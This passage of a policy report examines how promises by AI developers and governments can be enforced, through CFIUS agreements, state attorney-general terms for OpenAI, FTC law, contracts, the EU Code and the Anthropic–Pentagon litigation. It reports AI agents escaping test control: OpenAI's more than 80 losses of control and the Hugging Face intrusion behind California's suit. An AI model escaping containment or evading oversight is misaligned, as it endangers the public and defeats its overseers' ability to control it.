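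By law, the committee may accept a promise only if it concludes that the agreement resolves the risk. In deciding this, it must consider whether the terms are likely to be effective, whether the companies can comply in a verifiable way, and whether the government can monitor and enforce the terms.

Agreements often provide for a government-approved security officer and an outside monitor paid by the company. The committee must make sure that the monitor has no fiduciary duty to the company, meaning no legal duty to put the company's interests first. The monitor can then report bad news to the government without breaching a duty to the company. The White House Accord has no such rule for its auditors.

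In August 2024 the committee disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, an American phone company controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile had signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 to win approval for its merger with Sprint. The committee found that in 2020 and 2021 the company had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had been slow to report some of the incidents. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger. The penalty was less than 0.1 percent of T-Mobile's annual revenue.

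The Treasury raised the maximum later that year. For each breach of a new agreement, the committee can now impose a penalty of up to $5 million, the value of the deal or the value of the violator's stake in the American business, whichever is greatest. A foreign fund with a $5 billion stake in a developer could face a $5 billion penalty for one breach, more than twice the $1.95 billion fine in the earlier example.

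CFIUS can use this power only when a deal gives a foreign investor control of a developer or certain other rights, such as a board seat or access to sensitive technology. The agreement must also address a risk that the deal creates, so a general promise to let government testers examine new models would not easily qualify. These agreements are usually confidential, and outsiders rarely know whether a company has kept one.

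A former CFIUS official applied the committee's test to the White House Accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official found some promising ideas, but nothing that legally compels the companies to act or changes their commercial incentives. In the passage the official quotes, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. (The "should" in Infosecurity Magazine's account therefore seems to come from the Accord itself.) A government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could prove such a statement false. The official found the word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

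Companies accept CFIUS terms because they want permission for a deal. The White House offered the six signatories nothing in writing that it could later withhold, so stronger wording alone would not have made their commitments enforceable.

### What California and Delaware obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could withhold their agreement to OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities, and OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California. They told OpenAI's board that the plan "is subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a recapitalisation that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit kept control of the new corporation.

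Delaware spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the state's terms and, despite its title, resembles a contract. Both parties accept the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The table lists the main terms on safety and notice.

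| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' decisions on safety and security | Consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Motives are hard to prove |
| Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee decides when to act |
| Changes to the committee's authority | Advance notice of material changes | No minimum period |
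| Change of control, mission, the nonprofit's share rights or the location of headquarters | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents | Covers corporate changes only |
| Meetings | Company leaders available quarterly, and a committee of nonprofit directors twice a year | The agenda is open to negotiation |
| Safety incidents | No specific duty to report | A general promise of "timely information about its operations" before meetings |

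Delaware obtained similar safety terms in a Statement of No Objection, along with advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

The last row matters most for an event like the Hugging Face intrusion. The memorandum did not specifically require OpenAI to tell California about it, and OpenAI's general promise to provide information might have led to a report only at the next quarterly meeting. California can hire outside experts at the nonprofit's expense, a cheap remedy for capability asymmetry, but only to review corporate changes that require 21 days' notice.

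The memorandum sets no penalty either. If OpenAI broke a term, California could ask the court to order compliance. A claim for money would be harder, because the state would have to show what the breach had cost it. The attorney general also gave up his main leverage when the recapitalisation closed, much as the IMF did when it paid Ghana's last tranche. He made his non-objection conditional on OpenAI's information being accurate and reserved all his rights, so he might be able to reopen the matter if the company had misled him. But a judge would probably hesitate to undo a restructuring that investors had since relied on.

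Outsiders have trouble telling whether OpenAI has kept its commitments. In its *Update* (2026), Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, checked 20 of them. It rated five as kept and presumed that another eight had been. It had doubts about five more, including the duty to consider only the mission, and marked two as still to be determined. One of those two was the appointment of a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met the deadline for this by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

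Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more data. This counts against a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The testimony doesn't show that the states' agreements caused the delays, since the committee had held its authority since 2024. The agreements kept that authority with the nonprofit. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion.

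### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, four months after the intrusion, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute. Neither claim in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum.

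That choice is understandable. The memorandum has no clause about secure testing, and enforcing its closest term would require the state to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking. The Unfair Competition Law also carries penalties. OpenAI could not easily argue that the memorandum had settled its obligations, because the parties agreed that it would not determine their rights in other litigation. California might still use the memorandum as evidence of what the company had promised.

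California's unfair-competition claim against OpenAI depends partly on the company's public assurances. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. California argues that unsafe testing puts many people at risk and that the potential harm outweighs the tests' social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

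OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted communications. The state can also seek the records through a lawsuit, where it can demand documents and testimony and ask the judge to compel OpenAI to provide them.

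OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

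The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing. The suit may also discourage other developers from disclosing incidents, unless the law penalizes nondisclosure more heavily.

California wants an injunction that would make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants the company to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000.

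Courts can count misleading statements in a way that yields far more violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. At $2,500 each, the state would need 10 million violations to reach the $25 billion sanction calculated earlier, so the injunction is likely to matter more than the penalties. It would legally require OpenAI to provide the safeguards that it now provides voluntarily.

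A final judgment could take years. The Johnson & Johnson ruling came about six years after the state sued. California cities and counties brought a nuisance suit against makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled it in 2019. A judge can order interim safeguards much sooner if the state shows that it is likely to win and that waiting would do harm.

Other governments have turned to similar laws over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

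### How a promise becomes a deception claim

Federal law bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The FTC has long used this law against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies they had no legal duty to publish. A promise to a government can become enforceable in the same way if the company repeats it to customers.

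Suppose a developer says on its website that government testers examine every model for thirty days before release. If it then sells a model that the testers examined for only ten days, the statement is false, and a hospital that bought the model may have relied on it. If the website says only that the developer believes in outside testing, the FTC has little to disprove. And if the developer openly withdraws the promise before releasing the model, as Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, it has probably not misled anyone about that model.

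A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The coalition Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The new framework lacks the older one's commitment to stop developing any model that reaches a critical capability level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, whereas the older one also covers internal use. On outside evaluation, it says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Breaking the new framework can bring penalties under SB 53, so OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to draft it narrowly, though the coalition has no direct evidence of their motives. The older framework is still public, and falsely claiming to follow it could still be deceptive.

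The FTC is investigating several leading AI developers under this law for possible unfair or deceptive practices, an inquiry that became public in September 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 14 October the agency formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. These demands are not findings that either company broke the law.

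The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has promised strict enforcement of existing law but warned against new rules that would protect large companies from competitors. He is also a vice chair of the White House task force that is considering how liability laws apply to AI companies. The chance that the FTC would punish a breach it discovered (q in the earlier model) therefore depends heavily on the administration's policy.

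The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it often negotiates a consent order, a legally binding settlement that typically lasts 20 years. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and paid no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. That was about 9 percent of its revenue in the previous year, three times the percentage in the EU's AI Act.

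The same case gives less reason for confidence in outside checks. The order required Facebook to hire an assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, found the controls effective over a period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of users.

A consent order is probably the closest American instrument to a binding conditional commitment. A developer could agree to a trigger, such as the first internal use of a model above a certain capability, and to an independent monitor. The agency that issued the order could enforce those terms without first proving that the underlying conduct was illegal. But an agency generally needs an alleged violation to start negotiating, and it would rarely take on duties of its own, such as supplying a grid connection.

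### Clauses in government contracts

A government that buys AI can write a developer's promise into the contract. If the developer breaks it, the agency can usually withhold payment, terminate the contract or claim damages without waiting for a regulator. Termination can take only weeks, although an agency that relies on the model may be reluctant to terminate. The sanction is also limited by what the government spends, which may be small compared with a frontier developer's total revenue.

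The False Claims Act makes some broken promises more expensive. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, usually 15 to 30 percent. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts. The former employee who brought the case in 2015 received $2.61 million.

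The false statement must matter to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that if an agency knows of a violation and pays in full anyway, this is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter. An agency that knowingly pays despite a developer's breach could therefore weaken both its credibility and any later fraud case. The World Bank, which kept paying governments that had missed their conditions, did not have this legal reason to stop.

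So far, the US government has used procurement mainly to get the service it wants. According to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*, a 2025 executive order requires language models sold to federal agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order also calls for contracts that make vendors pay to remove their models if they fail to comply and do not fix the problem. A June 2026 presidential memorandum on national-security systems aims to stop vendors from interrupting or changing their models without federal approval. Fudan University reports that an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The government can thus impose detailed terms on developers, but these terms do not ensure outside safety testing, and a duty to keep a model running could delay an urgent safety fix.

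### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU combines a voluntary promise with a compulsory law. The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, commits signatories to assess severe risks, decide in advance which risks are acceptable and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

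A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the AI Act if it offers its models in the EU. For the most advanced models, the Act requires developers to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain adequate security. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, whereas other developers have to show that their own methods are adequate. A signatory that breaks the Code is not automatically fined, but it can no longer rely on the Code so easily to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission can investigate whether the developer has broken the Act.

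The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so it applies to the largest developers. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information or refusing access to a model for evaluation, and it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Only the Commission can impose these fines. Companies that build products on a developer's model can complain to the Commission but cannot make it act.

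The Commission's enforcement powers over these models date only from August 2026, but its record under the Digital Markets Act gives a rough idea of what to expect. The Commission opened investigations into Apple and Meta in March 2024 and thirteen months later fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. That was faster than the American cases above. Apple's fine was less than 0.2 percent of its turnover, though the law allows up to 10 percent, so an AI developer that breaks its promise may also be fined less than the maximum.

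The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Engadget reported that OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to a combination of GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model. The Commission might have a case over the released model, but probably not over a prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. California's nuisance claim does not depend on whether OpenAI sold anything.

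Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also open a formal dialogue with a developer when it has serious concerns about the risks of an advanced model. If the developer offers measures to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, the developer might offer to give outside testers access to its model and in return avoid an order to withdraw it.

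A case under a similar procedure in EU competition law shows how such a promise can fail. In 2009 Microsoft made a binding commitment to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. A software update left the choice out for 14 months from May 2011, and Microsoft attributed the omission to a technical error. The European Commission had relied on the company to report its own compliance, and opened an investigation only in July 2012. It fined Microsoft €561 million in March 2013.

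## What would hold the government to its side?

A developer can sometimes win compensation from a government that breaks a contract, but it can rarely force the government to keep buying its products or to keep the law unchanged. In 2026, Anthropic went to court after the Pentagon objected to terms in its contract and then used other powers against the company.

### The terms in dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without human control.

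Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This reversed the usual information asymmetry between developers and governments, because Anthropic might never learn of a forbidden use on a classified network.

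In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic on 24 February and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models without the two prohibitions.

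At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notices, issued under two different statutes, on 4 March.

### What each side argued

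The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company to request an exception to its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. A commander cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, and elected governments, not executives, are responsible for how a country fights. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its moral views.

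Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. He repeatedly offered to help the military switch suppliers.

Both sides took reasonable bargaining positions, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. The lawsuits were about whether it could also exclude Anthropic as a security risk.

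### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld that designation two to one on 25 September.

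| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a supply-chain risk under the statute? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
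| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, a later review was enough |
| Had the Pentagon ruled out milder measures? | No, it only asserted that none would work | Yes, it could reasonably prefer a clean break |

The government's case in California became much weaker as it went on. Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but the company showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it. The government then argued that a future model might arrive already sabotaged. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

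The D.C. Circuit's majority took a different view of what counts as a risk, holding that training models to refuse some tasks, as Anthropic does, could amount to manipulating a product. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the other verbs in the definition. Otherwise, she warned, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

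The different statutes explain much of this disagreement, but not the opposite findings about speech. Michael's memo of 2 March partly supports both courts. It listed Anthropic's contract terms as a reason for the higher risk, which fits the D.C. Circuit's account, and then listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which fits Lin's. Lin had the stronger evidence on the wider measures. A ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors would have covered work unrelated to defence, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

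The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October the company asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018, though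 three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

### What Anthropic could and could not win

Even in the California case, Anthropic did not get its contract terms back. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to compete for federal work and to criticise the government, but leaves the Pentagon free to choose a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses". So a court can limit how a government punishes a developer without requiring the government to honour the developer's conditions.

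The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also weaken a developer's main sanction against a government, withholding its models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) warns that the government could now designate an ordinary software supplier because it can cut off customers who do not pay. On that reading, a developer might lose its defence business for keeping the power to suspend its service if the government broke a promise. A right to suspend in a signed agreement might help, but the ruling makes that far from certain.

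Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation because investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the exclusion. A smaller developer might have given in to the threat before any court ruled.

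### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published parts of the text. It amended the agreement a few days later to add stronger wording on surveillance.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military and intelligence uses | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable laws |
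| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Means of checking | None after delivery | Cloud service only, with OpenAI's safety filters and security-cleared staff |

Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare was stronger than OpenAI's because it did not depend on the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the law and policy in force when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this, since it cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date. But it also permits use for all lawful purposes, and the government could argue that this means whatever is lawful at the time of use.

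OpenAI can check the government's compliance better than Anthropic could. Its filters could block a prohibited request, and its staff might notice a pattern of misuse, whereas Anthropic had to trust its customer. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in a memo to his employees, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may also apply to OpenAI's filters, because they too stop a model from performing tasks that the Pentagon might want.

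*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the original contracts that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, drawing on more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept sued to obtain. Each contract was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes for uses from logistics to combat. All four provide for a two-way exchange of information, which could in principle help a developer check how the military uses its models, but Anthropic still could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

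Many of the pages are heavily redacted, so outsiders have little chance of telling whether either side keeps its word. By contrast, they can read the Millennium Challenge Corporation's compacts in full. Some military details must stay secret, but a short public list of each party's duties would not reveal a target or a weakness.

### Why a state is hard to bind

A government that has kept the power to change its mind can do so without breaking a promise. The federal leases for data centres described earlier depended on an executive order, which the next president revoked. The Pentagon hardened its position within a single administration, only months after awarding Anthropic its contract. The government can also usually terminate federal contracts for its own convenience, in which case it pays for the work done and the cost of winding up, but not for the company's expected profit.

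Changes in the law are even harder to guard against. Under the unmistakability doctrine in American law, a contract limits the government's power to legislate only if its terms do so unmistakably. The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *United States v. Winstar*.

In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, regulators let the buyers count an accounting asset called goodwill towards their legally required capital. Congress sharply restricted this practice in 1989. Three buyers sued for breach of contract, and by then regulators had seized two of them.

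The government argued that it had never promised not to change the law. The Supreme Court ruled for the banks, seven to two, but the majority did not agree on the reasoning. Four justices considered the doctrine largely irrelevant. They read the contracts as leaving Congress free to legislate but making the government bear the cost if a new law prevented it from performing.

A developer should therefore ask for compensation rather than a promise that the law will stay the same. For example, a government might agree to pay a fixed sum for each day a grid connection is late, whatever the cause. By the earlier estimate, a year's delay would cost the owner of a 1,000-megawatt site about $5.5 billion, or $15 million a day. US officials could not promise to pay that sum indefinitely, because the Antideficiency Act bars them from committing money that Congress has not provided. The contract would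 need a ceiling on total payments and an appropriation to cover that amount.

*Winstar* also shows how slow compensation can be. One of the banks, Glendale Federal, won $909 million in 1999, but the government appealed and the award fell to $381 million. The courts finally settled that amount in 2004, 15 years after Congress had changed the law.

Sovereign immunity limits what a court can order the government to do. The United States can be sued only where Congress has consented, and in contract cases that consent mostly covers claims for money. If the government failed to build a promised grid connection, a court could award damages but would not normally order it to build one. Anthropic obtained an injunction in California because it relied on constitutional rights and the law governing federal agencies, not on a breach of contract.

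British law has a similar problem. In the *Amphitrite* case of 1921, the government had assured the owners of a Swedish ship that it could leave port if it brought in approved cargo, and then refused to let the ship go. The court held that the assurance was unenforceable because a government cannot contract away its freedom to act in the public interest, but it made an exception for commercial contracts. That exception would probably cover a promise to buy computing power, though it would not cover a promise not to regulate a model.

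### What a state may ask for in return

Constitutional law can also protect a developer from some of the terms a government wants. Under the American doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether.

In 2013, the US Supreme Court struck down a requirement that organisations receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use the money to dictate what recipients professed as their own belief. By the same reasoning, a government could probably require tests of a model it buys, but probably could not make the developer endorse its views on AI.

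The government has more latitude as a customer than as a regulator. In 1996 the Supreme Court heard the case of a Kansas rubbish collector who said he had lost his county contract because he criticised local officials. It held that contractors have free-speech rights, but that judges must weigh these against the government's interest in running its services well. Lin found that this more lenient test did not apply to Anthropic, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors went far beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would have lost under that test too. When she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

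Giving the government access for testing could expose a developer's trade secrets, which American law treats as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that required companies to give the government test data before they could sell pesticides. A company that knew the conditions when it submitted its data could not complain when the government used the data as the law allowed. But for some years the law had promised confidentiality, and the Court held that the government could owe compensation for breaking that promise.

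This suggests that a government can make access to a model a condition of a licence, as long as it states in advance what it will do with the information. It also gives developers a reason to get confidentiality promises written into law. Conditions on building permits are riskier. The Supreme Court requires a demand for land or money to be connected to the project's effects, and a model's capabilities have little to do with a data centre's traffic or water use. It is unclear whether that rule would cover a demand for test access.

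### Stabilisation clauses and arbitration

Foreign investors in mines, oil fields and power stations have long used a stronger protection called a stabilisation clause. This is a term in a contract with a state that protects the investor from later changes in the law. One type, a freezing clause, keeps the old law in force for the project. Another, an economic equilibrium clause, lets the new law apply but requires the state to make up the investor's loss.

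The clause is most useful when a court outside the state's control can enforce it. Many investment contracts and treaties let a foreign investor take a dispute to arbitrators, often at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes (ICSID). Each side usually appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides. More than 150 countries have agreed to enforce payment of an ICSID award as if it were a final judgment of their own courts. Collecting the money can still be difficult, because many states protect embassies, military property and other government assets from seizure.

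Duke Energy, an American electricity company, used this system against Peru, which had guaranteed the tax treatment of the company's investment in a legal stability agreement. The tax authority later reinterpreted the rules on company mergers and demanded more tax. In 2008 an ICSID tribunal found that Peru had broken the guarantee and awarded Duke Energy about $18 million, though it rejected part of the claim. The guarantee applied even though Peru had reinterpreted the law rather than changed it. A developer could face the same problem if a regulator reinterpreted the conditions for a permit.

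Critics object that fear of such claims discourages governments from regulating. After the tobacco company Philip Morris brought an arbitration claim over Australia's plain cigarette packaging, New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would not bring its own law into force until the legal challenges to Australia's were resolved. Philip Morris lost in 2015, and New Zealand's law took effect in 2018. The example shows that an investor can delay regulation even with a claim that fails. Researchers seldom find such clear evidence, because a law that a ministry quietly abandons leaves little trace.

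The objection is especially serious for AI, because safety rules written today may not cover the main dangers of a model released two years later. A freezing clause could exempt a developer from new rules just when they were needed. An equilibrium clause is not much better if it makes the public pay for every new safety test. A government could limit the damage by guaranteeing only specific benefits, such as the date and capacity of a grid connection, and excluding safety law from the clause. The developer would still bear the risk of stricter regulation, as most companies do.

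Investment treaties protect only foreign investors, so they would not help every developer. OpenAI could not use one against the United States, although it might against a foreign country where it had built a data centre. The treaties therefore bind host states, many of which already have less bargaining power, but not a developer's home state.

### When the enforcer is also a customer

On 4 December 2026, OpenAI announced that California's state and local agencies could use ChatGPT Enterprise at a discount, less than three weeks after the state's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face intrusion. Agencies pay half price for usage, with no monthly fee per user and no minimum purchase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*). California had arranged a similar half-price deal with Anthropic in the summer.

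The discount gives California a reason to stay on good terms with a company it is suing. If its agencies used ChatGPT services that would cost $800,000 at full price, they would save $400,000, as much as the smallest penalty calculated earlier for the lawsuit, and they could easily use more. The injunction California wants is worth much more to the public, but the savings appear in agencies' budgets at once and the lawsuit may take years.

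There is no evidence that OpenAI offered the discount to influence the case. In September, two months before California sued, it had announced that it would offer the same terms to state, local and tribal governments across the country. The attorney general is also elected separately from the governor, whose administration runs the state's technology department. This gives California some protection, because the attorney general decides whether to settle but does not have to find the money for a replacement.

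The Pentagon had no such separation. Hegseth was responsible for the contract negotiations and also had the power to designate Anthropic a security risk, so he could use that power to demand better terms. In California, the greater danger is that the state will be too lenient with OpenAI. Its agencies have no minimum purchase and two suppliers offering discounts, so they can still leave OpenAI easily, but leaving will become harder if they build their work around ChatGPT.

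## Can countries without leading developers obtain binding commitments?

Most countries without a leading developer have obtained only memoranda of understanding, which they cannot enforce. Large markets such as the EU can also pass laws that foreign developers must follow. But a developer's home government can still stop it from keeping a promise to a host state, and the United States intervened in this way twice in 2026.

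### What the memoranda promise

Anthropic signed an MOU with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information on 13 October 2026, a day before it opened an office there, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. The MOU covers safety, model evaluation, the economic effects of AI, and its use by businesses and public agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety* adds that Anthropic plans to hold technical exchanges with Singapore's testing institutions, share research and data, and advise the government as it develops its AI rules. That advice could help the government make up for having less expertise, but it would come from a company the rules apply to.

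Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's regional head of policy, said in The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* that Singapore does not get priority access to models before their commercial release. Its testers may therefore have to examine models that the public is already using. The US government has better terms. In May 2026, its testing centre announced agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often give the centre versions with weaker safeguards, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

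Sellitto also said that Anthropic would tell governments about worrying incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can". The day before, K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security in Singapore, had told an interviewer what his country and many others wanted from technology companies: "when some things happen, can we have full transparency immediately?"

Anthropic's wording lets the company decide what is responsible, so Singapore would struggle to show that a report was late. A developer could use the same wording to defend the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. Developers can fairly withhold some details for security reasons and still meet a fixed deadline for a short first notice.

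The table compares this MOU with three others.

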